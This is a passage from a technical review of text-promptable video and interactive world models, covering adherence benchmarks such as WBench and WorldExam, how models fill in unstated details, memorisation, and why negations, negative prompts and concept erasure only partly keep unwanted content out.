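Some of the damage to rare compositions came from a general breakdown. Of the 103 clips that the larger scale spoiled, 33 showed no coherent scene, only blank frames or abstract textures. The other 70 were coherent videos of the common version, such as an ordinary sunrise without the requested stars. The improvement on negations is also hard to reconcile with the explanation based on demand. Failing negations had higher demand on CogVideoX too, and if that reflected a push towards the forbidden content, amplifying the push should have made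 the results worse.

The same test wasn't possible on HunyuanVideo, because its developers built the guidance into the network during training and left no weight w to adjust. Developers often distil interactive world models for speed, which may also leave users with no guidance weight to raise.

People also use the two kinds of system differently. The sandcastle prompt had to specify the whole clip in advance. In an interactive world that accepts new prompts during a session, the user can build the castle first and type "a wave washes it flat" when the wave should come. The system then has to carry out a single instruction on time instead of placing an event late in a clip, and the interactive benchmarks test this more directly.

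### WBench

*WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 289 cases with 1,058 turns of interaction. The benchmark comes from Fudan University and the LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese technology company. Meituan also developed one of the tested models, LongCat-Video, but that model's middling scores show no sign of favourable treatment.

Each case starts with an initial frame and a written description of the scene, visual style, viewpoint and main subject, followed by a sequence of two to nine instructions. Some instructions move the camera or the character, while others make the subject perform an action ("knead dough"), change the surroundings ("drawbridge lowers") or switch between first-person and third-person views.

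WBench tests text and camera control separately. It tests navigation on all 20 models, using each model's usual controls, but tests the other kinds of request only on the nine models that take text instructions. Most of these nine are ordinary video generators, and only YUME 1.5 was built as an interactive world model. To make the video generators interactive, Ying and colleagues generated each new clip from the last frame of the previous one and a prompt that combined the scene description with the next instruction.

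A vision-language model scored the stated content. For the scene, it checked whether the elements visible at the start stayed consistent and whether described elements outside the first frame, such as a river behind the camera, eventually appeared. For the subject, it compared appearance and movement with the description. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Scene | Subject | Changes to surroundings | Subject's actions | Switches of viewpoint |
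|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 |
| Wan 2.7 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 55.0 |
| YUME 1.5 | 53.1 | 91.7 | 57.8 | 47.0 | 16.7 |
| LongCat-Video | 53.1 | 91.5 | 50.4 | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Genie 3 | 61.1 | 83.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Happy Oyster | 57.4 | 91.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LingBot-World | 51.6 | 93.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

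The subject scores are high almost everywhere, but the first frame usually shows the subject already, so a model can score well by preserving that frame even if the text has no effect. The scene scores are more revealing because they include things the first frame doesn't show. If the visible and off-screen parts count equally, a model that preserved the first frame perfectly and never produced the river would score 50, and many models score only slightly higher.

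The scores for changes and actions give partial credit, so they are not success rates. For each turn, the judge asks five yes-or-no questions: whether anything changed, whether the requested event occurred, whether it finished, whether the details were right and whether the result was free of anomalies. Each "yes" earns one point. A model could therefore score 80 by getting one detail wrong in every turn, or by completing four of five turns perfectly and failing the fifth entirely. The test for viewpoint switches is stricter, because a turn counts only if it meets all three criteria. The best models scored 55% on this test, and the average was 30.7%.

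Performance also declined as sessions went on. Between the first turn and the fourth or later turns, the score for changes to the surroundings fell by 13 points and the score for the subject's actions fell by 9. Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.7 stayed fairly stable. Ying and colleagues attribute the decline to visual errors that accumulate from clip to clip.

To validate the scoring, 400 crowdworkers compared videos from different models. Their rankings closely matched the automatic ones, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 on all ten aspects checked. This supports the order of the models, but it doesn't show that people would also give a model a score of 84 when the automated judge does.

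### Hy-Nomas-Bench and iWorld-Bench

Tencent's Hy Visual Generation Team (2026), in *Hy-Nomas*, introduced a world model and Hy-Nomas-Bench, a benchmark of 280 cases. Sixty cases use free-form text instructions over several turns, 100 test camera navigation, 60 alternate between text and camera control, and 60 test whether a place looks the same when the camera returns to it. The alternating cases address a gap in WBench, since a user of a real interactive world will often type an instruction, walk around and then type another.

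Groups of three human annotators compared Tencent's Hy-Nomas with one competitor at a time. On following text instructions, Hy-Nomas won 65.0% of comparisons against Alibaba's Happy Oyster and 75.0% against LingBot-World v2. Its win rate against LingBot-World v2 was also 75.0% in the alternating cases. One prompt involved a spatula, a cutting board and strawberries that had to end up in a glass bowl. LingBot-World v2 showed a knife but no spatula, and Happy Oyster never moved the strawberries into the bowl. The comparison included Genie 3 only in the camera and memory tests because its official interface didn't accept text instructions during a session.

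The developers of the winning model designed the test, and several features of the set-up could have helped their model. Competitors that needed a starting image received the first frame that Hy-Nomas had generated. Tencent had to adapt LingBot-World v2 to accept free-form text, because that model's own text control selects from proposals written by another model.

Hy-Nomas also uses a language model to rewrite each request as a detailed, structured description for the video network. Adherence got noticeably worse when Tencent replaced its specially trained rewriter with the general-purpose model it was based on. The win rates therefore measure the rewriter and the video network together. They are the right measure for users who want to know what a typed prompt will produce, but they show little about how closely the video network follows its own text input.

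A model can also win three-quarters of its pairwise comparisons while failing to follow most of its instructions, if its competitor does worse. The win rates in *Hy-Nomas* therefore can't be converted into the probability that a requested spatula appears.

A third benchmark, *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), tests text only as a way to steer the camera. The project, led by Tsinghua University, evaluated 14 models, none presented as the team's own, on 4,900 tasks. Five models received camera movements as written commands, and their accuracy in following the requested path ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 out of 1. The two models controlled by discrete key-like signals scored 0.70 and 0.75. Text seems somewhat less precise for giving directions, although the models also differ in other respects. None of the tasks checks whether requested objects or events appear.

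### Adherence as a measure of constraint

Measuring how much a prompt constrains the simulated world requires comparing how often the stated content appears with the prompt and without it. Adherence benchmarks mostly estimate only the first rate, averaged over many prompts, so a high score can partly reflect content that would have appeared anyway.

In a small check on negations, Kang and Zwicker removed the exclusions from eight prompts, and the judge found the easier scene in only four of the resulting clips. Some of the others apparently met the exclusion even though the prompt no longer stated it. Mochi's success rate of 63.5% on negations must include some clips that would have met the exclusion anyway, so it overstates the effect of the word "no". The researchers already have an easier version of each of their 1,200 prompts, and generating several clips from each easier version would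 provide the missing baseline. For WBench, the equivalent would be to run each case from the same first frame without the written description.

Average adherence can also make a detailed prompt look more reliable than it is. Suppose a prompt names ten objects and each appears in 90% of rollouts. The average is 90%, but if the objects appear independently, all ten appear in only about 35% of rollouts (0.9¹⁰). A user making a film may accept a missing object, but someone who needs a particular test environment may have to discard the rollout.

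The more basic limit is that a judge of adherence checks a list of what the prompt says. If the prompt describes a room with one door, one box and one robot, the judge looks for those three things. It could give full marks to a room that also contains a staircase and a sleeping dog, unless it reads "one" as ruling out other objects. In the guidance experiments, the average colour saturation of the rare-composition clips increased from 0.400 to 0.467 as the guidance scale rose from 4.5 to 9.0. The prompts did not ask for stronger colours, but the labels did not record this change, so a snowy beach in garish colours still counted as a success.

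WBench does check for some things beyond the list. Its questions about each requested change include one about anomalies, and its physics test penalises unrelated objects that appear unexpectedly. But that penalty is part of a broader score for cause and effect, so it doesn't give a count of unrequested objects. It also targets things that appear without a cause, so a staircase that comes into view when the user turns around would probably not be penalised, even if the prompt never mentioned one.

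## How the model fills in what the prompt does not state

Every generated world contains details that are not in its prompt. Some of them follow from the prompt. For example, "A room with one door, one box and one robot" implies a wall, because a door needs a wall around it. Other details are typical but not required. Most rooms have a lamp or a window, but a dark cellar would also fit the prompt. The rest are arbitrary. The door could be to the left or right of the box, and both arrangements fit the prompt equally well.

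If a prompt doesn't mention a lamp or say which side the door is on, a planner working from a PDDL file would treat the lamp as absent and would not need the door's position. A video network has to draw something in each case. It generates required content such as walls, optional content such as lamps, and variable details such as the door's position from the same denoising estimate. Anyone judging the result still has to distinguish them, because leaving out a wall is a mistake but leaving out a lamp is not. A door on the left is never a mistake in a single world, but if every world has it there, a robot that trains in them will never practise with a door on the right.

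### Truth in fiction

Philosophers and literary theorists have long asked a similar question about stories, which also leave most of their worlds undescribed. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, answered it using the possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. On his account, a statement is true in the fiction if it is true in the ones that differ least from our own world. He also offered a second version, which compares them with the world as the story's community of origin believed it to be.

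Ryan (1980) named the corresponding rule for readers in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure*. According to the handbook entry *possible worlds*, readers imagine a fictional world as close to the real one as the text allows. If a text mentions a winged horse, they picture an ordinary horse with wings. Baroni quotes a later version of the rule in which a blue deer resembles real deer except in colour.

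These accounts deal well with the wall and fairly well with the lamp, but they don't settle the position of the door, because it differs among the closest worlds. So on Lewis's analysis, neither "the door is on the left" nor "the door is on the right" is true in the fiction. A novel can leave the position open, but a video has to show the door in one place or the other.

A network also has no direct access to the real world, which Lewis and Ryan use as the standard. It learns from videos that over-represent what people like to film. An experiment with artificial videos shows that a network can fail to follow even a weaker version of minimal departure, in which it gives unstated details the same values, in the same proportions, as its training data.

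### The Moving Alphabet experiment

In *Moving Alphabet* (2026), Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Purdue University trained video generators on clips of one to three letters drifting across a black background. A program chose each letter's font, colour, size, rotation and movement independently, with every value equally likely. It also wrote the captions, one of which begins "A medium light green lowercase x in handwritten font, rotated 315 degrees." The researchers therefore knew exactly how often each value occurred and what each caption mentioned, which nobody knows for web video.

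The model has 800 million parameters and a standard text-to-video design. The researchers removed only one attribute at a time (colour, size or direction of movement) from every training caption to see what the model generates when captions never mention a detail. They trained the model with four random seeds for each attribute, then measured how often each value of that attribute appeared in the generated clips. They set the guidance weight to 1 so that guidance amplified nothing.

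They compared the generated clips with the training clips using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In its usual form it is

KL = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the share of generated letters with the value x, Q(x) is the share in the training data, and the sum runs over all possible values. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

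Because raw KL values are hard to picture, the last column of the table gives hypothetical shares that would produce each one if the model favoured one value and divided the rest evenly. For size, if 45% of the letters came out in one size and 27.5% in each of the other two, the KL would be 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.333) + 2 × 0.275 × ln(0.275/0.333) ≈ 0.029.

| Attribute removed from captions | Mean KL over four seeds | Share of each value in training | Share of one favoured value that would give this KL |
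|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.099 | 10% (ten colours) | about 26% |
| Size | 0.029 | 33% (three sizes) | about 45% |
| Direction | 0.006 | 25% (four quadrants) | about 30% |

Each seed favoured different colours. The size results also varied widely, with KL values from 0.003 to 0.056. In the same simple case, those values would mean that between 37% and just under 50% of the letters were one size.

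Zheng and colleagues write that size developed the largest bias, but colour had a larger one unless their mean KL of 0.099 for colour is a misprint. That mean is more than three times the mean for size. Part of the gap could come from colour having ten possible values and size three, which makes the highest possible KL ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for colour and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for size. Colour is still ahead after dividing by these maximums, at about 4.3% against 2.6%. In the caption of their chart, they write only that both attributes develop biases that depend on the seed.

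Direction stayed close to even because the captions still gave each letter's start and end positions, which largely determine where it is heading. In other words, direction was implied content, while colour and size were arbitrary. (An even spread alone doesn't prove that each letter moved the right way, because a model that picked directions at random would also produce one.)

The colour result is the most informative for promptable worlds. The training data didn't favour any colour, so the models couldn't have copied a preference from it. Each training run produced its own default colour, which nobody could have predicted from the data or the captions. However, the preference is only partial, since a model that gives one colour to a quarter of its letters still uses the other nine.

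In this experiment, no training caption mentioned the missing attribute. A short prompt to a commercial model is a different case, because that model's training captions probably did mention colours, even though the prompt does not. The experiment applies best to details that captions almost never contain, such as how slippery a floor is.

Adding such details to the prompt may not help much either. In another part of the study, the researchers randomly removed attributes from the training captions, then tested the models with complete descriptions. Models trained on complete captions gave the letters the requested colour about 95% of the time, compared with 39% when half the attributes were missing. Later fine-tuning on up to 10,000 correctly captioned clips fully restored picture quality for a model whose captions had lacked 10% of the attributes, but recovered less than a fifth of the loss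 when 30% or more were missing. The researchers advise developers to caption the attributes they care about, but acknowledge that no caption of a real video can be complete.

### Default images

The best evidence from everyday use comes from still images. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) found that unrelated prompts to Midjourney, a popular image generator, sometimes produce nearly the same picture, which they call a default image. The term refers to a whole picture, while "default" in the narrower sense means the usual value of one attribute.

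They first wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They found ten pictures that recurred among the 520 resulting images. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

All 520 images used the same random seed, so they started from the same noise, which probably accounts for some of the resemblance. When the researchers changed the seed, one prompt produced different default images that shared only some motifs. Longer prompts also weakened the effect, and once a prompt contained a word the model recognised, that word determined the picture.

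The larger part of the study used 757,728 images that Midjourney users made from prompts of at most 25 characters. A program grouped images that looked alike, then discarded groups whose prompts shared words or had similar meanings. This left 4,715 groups of 36,243 images in total, or about 4.8% of the set. Simonen and colleagues caution that this percentage depends on their filters and isn't an estimate of how common default images are on Midjourney. The groups are also only candidates for default images, because a Finnish word and its English translation could pass the filters as unrelated prompts even if the model understood both and correctly drew the same thing. None of the ten pictures from the manual study appeared in the larger set, which the researchers attribute to users' random seeds.

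Users may not notice when the model has filled a gap. In a survey with 48 participants, people saw an image next to a prompt that asked for a raven on a woman's head, but the image came from a prompt with the nonsense word "Greagoft" in place of the raven. They rated their satisfaction with it at 4.9 out of 7 on average, about the same as the 4.6 they gave an image made from the prompt shown. When a similar substitution changed another picture more visibly, the average fell to 2.6.

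### Hallucinated attributes

Even a prompt that the model interprets correctly leaves details unstated. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) propose the term hallucination for the details that image models add. They divide these additions into objects (a rider on a requested horse), attributes (a white coat on a requested doctor) and relations (a leash between a requested man and dog). If a prompt names an object without describing it, any attribute of that object in the image that the prompt doesn't imply is an attribute hallucination. They argue that tests of prompt adherence, which ignore such additions, give only a lower bound on performance.

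Taken literally, the definition covers too much. A wedding cake in a picture must have some colour, so every picture of a cake would contain a hallucination unless the prompt specified the colour. The examples suggest a better criterion, because they describe what a model does consistently, such as always drawing the cake white and tiered. Testing for this would require generating many images from one prompt and comparing the spread of values with some reference. Choosing the reference is difficult. For doctors, it could be an equal split between women and men or the share of women in a particular country's medical register. Kasaei and Rohban don't discuss this choice, and their position paper reports no measurements.

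### Reading a detail before it is visible

Unstated details form at different points as the image network removes noise. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about an image from the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating the image. Some questions were about details the prompt had left out. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question asked what colour the letter was, and the correct answer for that image was dark green.

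One test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 28 denoising steps, and 3,000 questions about details the prompt did not state. At steps 6, 13 and 21, the activation reader answered more accurately than a vision-language model given the best available preview of the picture. The gap was especially large at step 6, when many of the details were still blurred or invisible in the preview.

Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6. Answers about colour, texture, clothing and hair improved much more over the later steps. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a poor early score may mean that the detail is not settled yet or that the reader cannot extract it. They studied one image model, and another language model graded the answers, with no human checking the grades.

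The researchers also used the same reader to train small add-ons to the image network that push the picture towards a chosen attribute, such as rain or a watercolour style. When they allowed only small changes to the rest of the picture, the attribute appeared in 40.6% of images, compared with 16.8% for an existing method. With larger changes allowed, the rates were 81.2% and 75.8%. This suggests that developers could eventually monitor, and perhaps correct, some unstated details before the picture is finished.

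### Games that Project Genie had learned

The model can also fill in details from particular works in its training data. In January 2026, Jay Peters, a reporter for The Verge, used Project Genie to make playable imitations of Nintendo games. Kotaku lists versions of Super Mario 64 and The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild, and a mixture of two Metroid Prime games. HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here* adds Elden Ring. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* notes that the tool had few restrictions on copyrighted material at first.

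Peters was trying to get worlds like these games, so the overall resemblance mostly comes from what his prompts stated. The paraglider in the Zelda world is a better example of the model filling something in. The hero opened one after jumping, which surprised Peters, according to Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026). He had learned that Google trained the model primarily on publicly available web data, and he suggested that this data included many videos of Breath of the Wild players jumping and then gliding. If so, a few words of prompt were enough for the model to add both the paraglider and a rule about when it opens. Shortly before he published, Project Genie stopped generating worlds based on Super Mario 64. The stated reason was the interests of third-party content providers.

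This does not show that the model memorised any footage. Research on image models uses a stricter standard for memorisation. *TACO* (2026) distinguishes global memorisation, where a model reproduces a training image's whole layout and often its fine details, from local memorisation, where it reproduces one region while the rest varies. A hero who glides whenever he jumps could come from a general pattern across thousands of clips rather than a copy of any one of them. Outsiders can't easily check which it is, because Google hasn't published the training videos.

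Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain mathematically how copying can happen in image models that use classifier-free guidance. Suppose the network has fitted one caption and its image x* so closely that the caption alone makes it predict x* from the first denoising step. Its prediction without text at that step is close to μ, the average of the training images. The guidance formula then gives approximately

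guided ≈ μ + w × (x* − μ)

With w = 6, guidance multiplies the difference between the memorised image and the average by six. By the last step, both predictions can be close to x*. If they are, their combination is too, and the finished picture is a copy. This argument assumes a nearly ideal network.

Researchers have also begun to study replication and memorisation in video diffusion models, and *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two such studies. In a promptable world, a prompt close to a famous game or film could bring in much more of it than the user asked for.

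### From pictures to interactive worlds

Findings about image generators apply most directly to the start of a session. In Project Genie, Nano Banana Pro generates the preview image, according to Slashdot's *Google's Project Genie Lets You Generate Your Own Interactive Worlds* (2026). If that model usually draws doctors in white coats, a prompt that mentions a doctor will probably produce a world that starts with a white coat, and the video network will continue from there. Users can correct visible defaults by editing the preview.

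Everything outside the preview comes from the world model. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford project, gave Genie 3 a photograph of migrant workers from the 1930s. When the user turned around, the model had generated a dusty, detailed scene behind the camera that suited the period, although the photograph contained nothing of the kind. A historian could easily mistake the scene for documentation. It is a good example of typical content, but we can't tell from a single session whether Genie 3 would add the same scenery to every photograph from the Depression.

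The defaults in the Moving Alphabet study probably carry over to interactive models in some form, since developers often build these models from ordinary text-to-video generators, but how strongly is unknown. Distilling a model for speed could narrow the range of results further. It also leaves only a few denoising steps, so the order in which details became readable over 28 steps may not apply.

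None of these studies counted unstated attributes in an interactive world, but the measurement would be simple. A tester could generate several hundred worlds from one short prompt, record which side the door is on or what colour the box is, and calculate the KL divergence between the observed distribution and the one they want. They would have to repeat the test for every new version of the model, because in the alphabet study the colours the model produced most often changed with each training run, even on the same data.

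### WorldExam

A model should add some things the prompt does not state. When a robot walks into a stack of boxes, for example, users expect the boxes to fall even if the prompt doesn't say so. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on whether they supply such consequences. It covers 20 models and has 1,474 cases, but only nine of the models can reliably control a visible character, which most of the tests of these consequences require.

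A typical case pairs a starting image with one instruction, such as moving the character forward. The image shows something in the character's way, and the instruction doesn't specify what should happen. The character should climb stairs, a loose object should move on contact, a rigid object should block the way, and a bystander might step aside or stop. Other cases test physical processes such as swinging and pouring. For terrain cases, software reconstructs the scene in 3D and checks whether the character's height follows the ground. For the rest, a vision-language model answers a checklist about ten frames, so the scores out of 100 include partial credit. The table shows six of the nine models.

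| Model | Controlled by | Character moves as instructed | Terrain | Objects | Bystanders | Physical processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World | keys | 55.5 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 60.4 | 33.4 |
| WorldPlay | keys | 49.8 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 26.9 |
| Veo 3.1 | text | 37.3 | 44.7 | 76.0 | 85.1 | 61.8 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | text | 36.5 | 61.6 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 63.8 |
| Vidu Q3 | text | 27.7 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 61.2 |
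| Kling 2.5 | text | 28.4 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 66.8 | 32.0 |

The two key-controlled models moved the character more accurately than any text-controlled model. But they mostly did worse at simulating the consequences of that movement, often leaving an object unaffected by a collision or letting the character walk through it. Kling 2.5 was the only text-controlled model whose object and physics scores were no better than those of the key-controlled models. It also had the highest average visual quality of the text-controlled models, so high visual quality does not show that a model's world responds correctly to the character's actions.

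This result is discouraging for interactive worlds, because the models that people can steer continuously were less responsive. But only two such models were tested, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. Yang and colleagues note that some of the commercial text-controlled systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating anything, so a hidden language model may have added "the boxes fall over" to the text. Every case also starts from a picture chosen to make the expected reaction possible, so the scores don't measure how a model would respond to a text prompt alone. Human annotators largely agreed with the automatic checklist scores (a rank correlation of 0.86 over 800 videos), though less so for bystanders (0.70).

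WorldExam rewards models for adding content the prompt does not state, while Kasaei and Rohban treat such content as a symptom of bias. These positions are mostly compatible because they concern different kinds of content. WorldExam mainly tests what the scene implies, and a model that lets a robot walk through a box is wrong under any reading of the prompt. The doctor's gender and the colour of the cake are typical or arbitrary details, for which the concern is that a model always makes the same choice.

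A bystander in a robot's path may well step aside, and WorldExam counts it as a failure if the person does not react. But real people sometimes fail to notice a robot or refuse to move. A world model that scored 100 on this test might contain only pedestrians who react to the robot. That would be fine in a game but dangerous in a simulator for training delivery robots. Some training runs need to include inattentive pedestrians, and neither the benchmark nor a short prompt requires them.

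## Whether a prompt can keep something out

Most safety guarantees are claims that something never happens, for example that the box is never in the doorway while the door is open. A verifier can prove this for the PDDL room because the closed-world assumption treats anything the file omits as false. A prompt has no such assumption, so its writer has to exclude things explicitly, and those words are only one more input to the network's estimate.

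Suppose the author writes the assumption into the prompt: "A room with one door, one box and one robot. Nothing else exists in this world." A PDDL file wouldn't need the second sentence. Nobody could take it literally in a prompt, because a room also needs a floor, walls and some light. A human reader would guess which unlisted things the author meant to allow, such as a door handle, and which to exclude, such as a cat.

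If a prompt says that a room contains a robot, a door and nothing else, the network generates whatever its training associates with those words, perhaps a bare grey room. Such a prompt could well reduce clutter, but no step in the computation sets the probability of everything the prompt leaves out to zero. When the robot opens the door, the network still has to generate something behind it.

How well the sentence would work is unknown, because researchers have mainly tested exclusions that name what to leave out, such as "no streetlights". They could easily test it by generating a few hundred rooms with the sentence and a few hundred without it, then counting the extra objects in each set.

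### Why "no" has so little effect

Many image and video generators process prompts with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Training makes a picture's encoding, a list of numbers, similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions in the same batch. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP typically gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" almost the same encoding. A training batch rarely contains both a caption and its negation, so CLIP can usually find the right match from "dog" and "grass" alone.

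*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested CLIP-like models with multiple-choice questions. The models did well when the correct caption described what was in the picture, but often scored well below chance when it stated what was missing. The paper calls this affirmation bias.

Captions are part of the problem because they describe what a picture shows and rarely mention what is absent. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain a negation. This shortage also affects generators that don't use CLIP. For example, *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports that the video model Wan 2.2 has a text encoder based on the language model T5. Even if that encoder represents "no vehicles" correctly, the video network still has to learn from captioned clips what the phrase should look like.

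### Two benchmarks and a missing comparison

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo et al., 2026) tested eleven image-model configurations on 4,800 prompts, with four images per prompt. The prompts include matched pairs such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image passes only if every named object appears, so a model can't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. Detection software scores the images, and on 600 images it agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

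Nine of the eleven configurations scored lower on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Colour showed the largest drop, from 85.0% to 31.3%. The scores were almost equal (45.8% and 43.2%) for whether two objects were near or far apart. Across the benchmark, the most common failure was an image that showed what the prompt had excluded, which accounted for 41.5% of all failed statements.

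The colour score is surprisingly low. Most cups aren't red, so a model that ignored "non-red" should usually pass. The word "red" therefore probably made red cups more likely. Elfatairy and colleagues can't confirm this, because they didn't test prompts that leave the colour out.

In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for objects and other content. They collected 200 prompts to which the image model FLUX-dev often adds something nobody requested, such as a bathtub for "A bathroom". The unrequested content was absent from 14.38% of images made with the plain prompt. Adding "without" and the name of that content to the prompt lowered that share to 3.88%.

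*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati et al., 2026) presents the second benchmark, which contains 759,869 prompt pairs. One prompt in each pair requests something and the other excludes it, as in "a tiger is present" and "the tiger is absent". Human annotators examined images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 generated for 300 of these pairs, and they saw the excluded content in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts. The study also scored six models automatically, but the automatic labels agreed with human labels only slightly better than chance, so the human figures are a better guide.

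The content appeared under the negated prompt alone in only 3 of the 600 image pairs. This is consistent with the bathtub result because the studies used different baselines. Gautam and colleagues compared a negated prompt with one that requests the content, while Ko and colleagues compared a negated prompt with one that doesn't mention the content. Together, the results suggest that "without a lamp" often works like a slightly weaker request for a lamp.

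Gautam and colleagues found that prompts had a larger effect on all three open models when they used an opposite, such as "dirty" instead of "clean", than when they used "no" or "not". "An empty highway" should therefore work better than "a highway with no vehicles". Many exclusions have no such opposite, though; for example, there is no common word for a room without a second box.

A better text encoder seems to help less. *Know "No" Better* (2025) retrained CLIP on captions that contain negations and reported that image generators followed negations better with the new encoder. When Elfatairy and colleagues tested it in Stable Diffusion 1.5, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, though the two runs used different guidance scales, so the results aren't directly comparable. According to *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), earlier encoders trained on one type of negation did worse than ordinary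 CLIP on another.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt is a separate text field for unwanted content. The user types "vehicles" there, without a "no", so the encoder doesn't have to understand negation. In the usual method, the prediction for the unwanted content replaces the no-text prediction in classifier-free guidance:

guided = negative + w × (conditional − negative)

In the earlier guidance example, the prediction with the prompt was 0.5 and the weight was 6. If the prediction for "vehicles" is 0.6, the guided value is 0.6 + 6 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.0, which is farther from the "vehicles" prediction than 0.5 was.

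Ko and colleagues compared this method with several others on their 200 prompts. They used FLUX-dev, with 28 denoising steps, and the faster FLUX-schnell, with four. They used a vision-language model to judge whether the content was absent and to rate image quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | FLUX-dev: absent | FLUX-dev: quality | FLUX-schnell: absent | FLUX-schnell: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 14.38% | 4.73 | 24.50% | 4.48 |
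| "Without" in the prompt | 3.88% | 4.77 | 4.12% | 4.51 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 71.12% | 3.91 | 31.38% | 2.46 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance | 66.62% | 4.66 | 58.25% | 4.45 |
| Removal afterwards with Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.75% | 4.72 | 71.62% | 4.55 |
| Orthogonal negative guidance (their own) | 86.88% | 4.63 | 85.25% | 4.39 |

On the slower model, the negative prompt was far more effective than "without", but it reduced image quality. On the four-step model, it was much less effective and ruined many of the images. Distilled interactive world models also use few steps, so their results would probably be closer to those of the four-step model. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) addresses this weakness by applying the subtraction inside the network's attention layers, and reports that the method also works on video.

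In the only video test with figures, the share of clips that violated the exclusion rose from 36.25% to 41.75% when Kang and Lin (2026), in *NEGATE*, used ordinary negative prompts on Mochi. Timing is one possible reason. *VSF* (2025) describes earlier work in which a negative prompt neutralised unwanted content only after it had begun to form, and could induce it when applied too early.

### Corrections that steer away from named content

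Kang and Lin designed a more selective correction for Mochi. Software first extracts the excluded phrase from the prompt, such as "vehicles". At each denoising step, the video network then makes an additional prediction for that phrase. The method uses two differences:

- δ is the change that ordinary guidance makes to the no-text prediction.
- a is the change that the word "vehicles" alone would make.

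The product a · δ measures how far guidance pushes the video towards vehicles. If it exceeds a limit b, the method subtracts just enough of a to bring it back to the limit:

δ* = δ − λa, where λ = max(0, a · δ − b) / ‖a‖²

For example, suppose the change has only two components, δ = (3, 2), with a = (1, 0) and b = 0. The corrected change is (0, 2), which removes the push towards vehicles and keeps the rest of the prompt's effect. The limit is loose at first, while the scene takes shape, and tightens later.

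This correction reduced violations on Mochi from 36.25% to 23.00%. With a fixed limit, the rate was 30.25%. Kang and Zwicker also found that 7.5% of the negation clips that had been fine without the correction failed with it. The automated judge used the same extracted phrase as the method, so it could miss mistakes in the extraction. In a separate study, 50 people compared clips for eight prompts and mostly preferred the corrected ones.

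In the formula, the correction limits the text's influence but leaves the no-text prediction unchanged, so violations can remain. If the network tends to put cars on highways even without text, a car can still appear.

The method of Ko and colleagues removes only the part of the unwanted signal that doesn't overlap with the wanted prompt. It suppressed unwanted content best in their comparison, but about one image in eight still contained it. Like negative prompts, both corrections need a name for what they should remove, because "anything else" doesn't give them a direction to steer away from.

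### Concept erasure

Concept erasure means editing a model so that it no longer generates something, whatever the user types. The method in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* intervenes in a video model's text encoder. Its tests cover nudity, celebrities, artists' styles and everyday objects such as parachutes. The main measure is the percentage of generated frames in which classifiers still detect the erased concept.

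Even after developers edit a world model's text encoder to erase an object, the object can still appear. A starting photograph can contain it, and the video network can add it without any cue from the text. Developers also have to erase each concept separately.

Erasure may not be permanent either. *PROBE* (2026) reviews research in which people recovered erased concepts from image models, and concludes that suppressing an output doesn't show that the model has lost the concept. In video, *VideoEraser* (2025) reports that such recovery was less frequent with its method than with earlier ones, but this doesn't prove that the concepts are gone.

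### Filtered training data and output filters

Developers can also remove unwanted content before training. A network trained without any footage of vehicles should be much less able to draw one than a network with an edited text encoder. None of the studies above measured this for a promptable world. The filter would also have to be extremely thorough. If 1% of ten million clips contain the unwanted object and the filter catches 99.9% of those, 100 remain in the training set.

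Filtering also affects every future use of the model. A driving simulator without pedestrians would be useless for teaching a car to avoid them. Even after filtering, a network might combine parts it has seen, such as wheels, windows and metal panels, into something that looks like the object that was filtered out.

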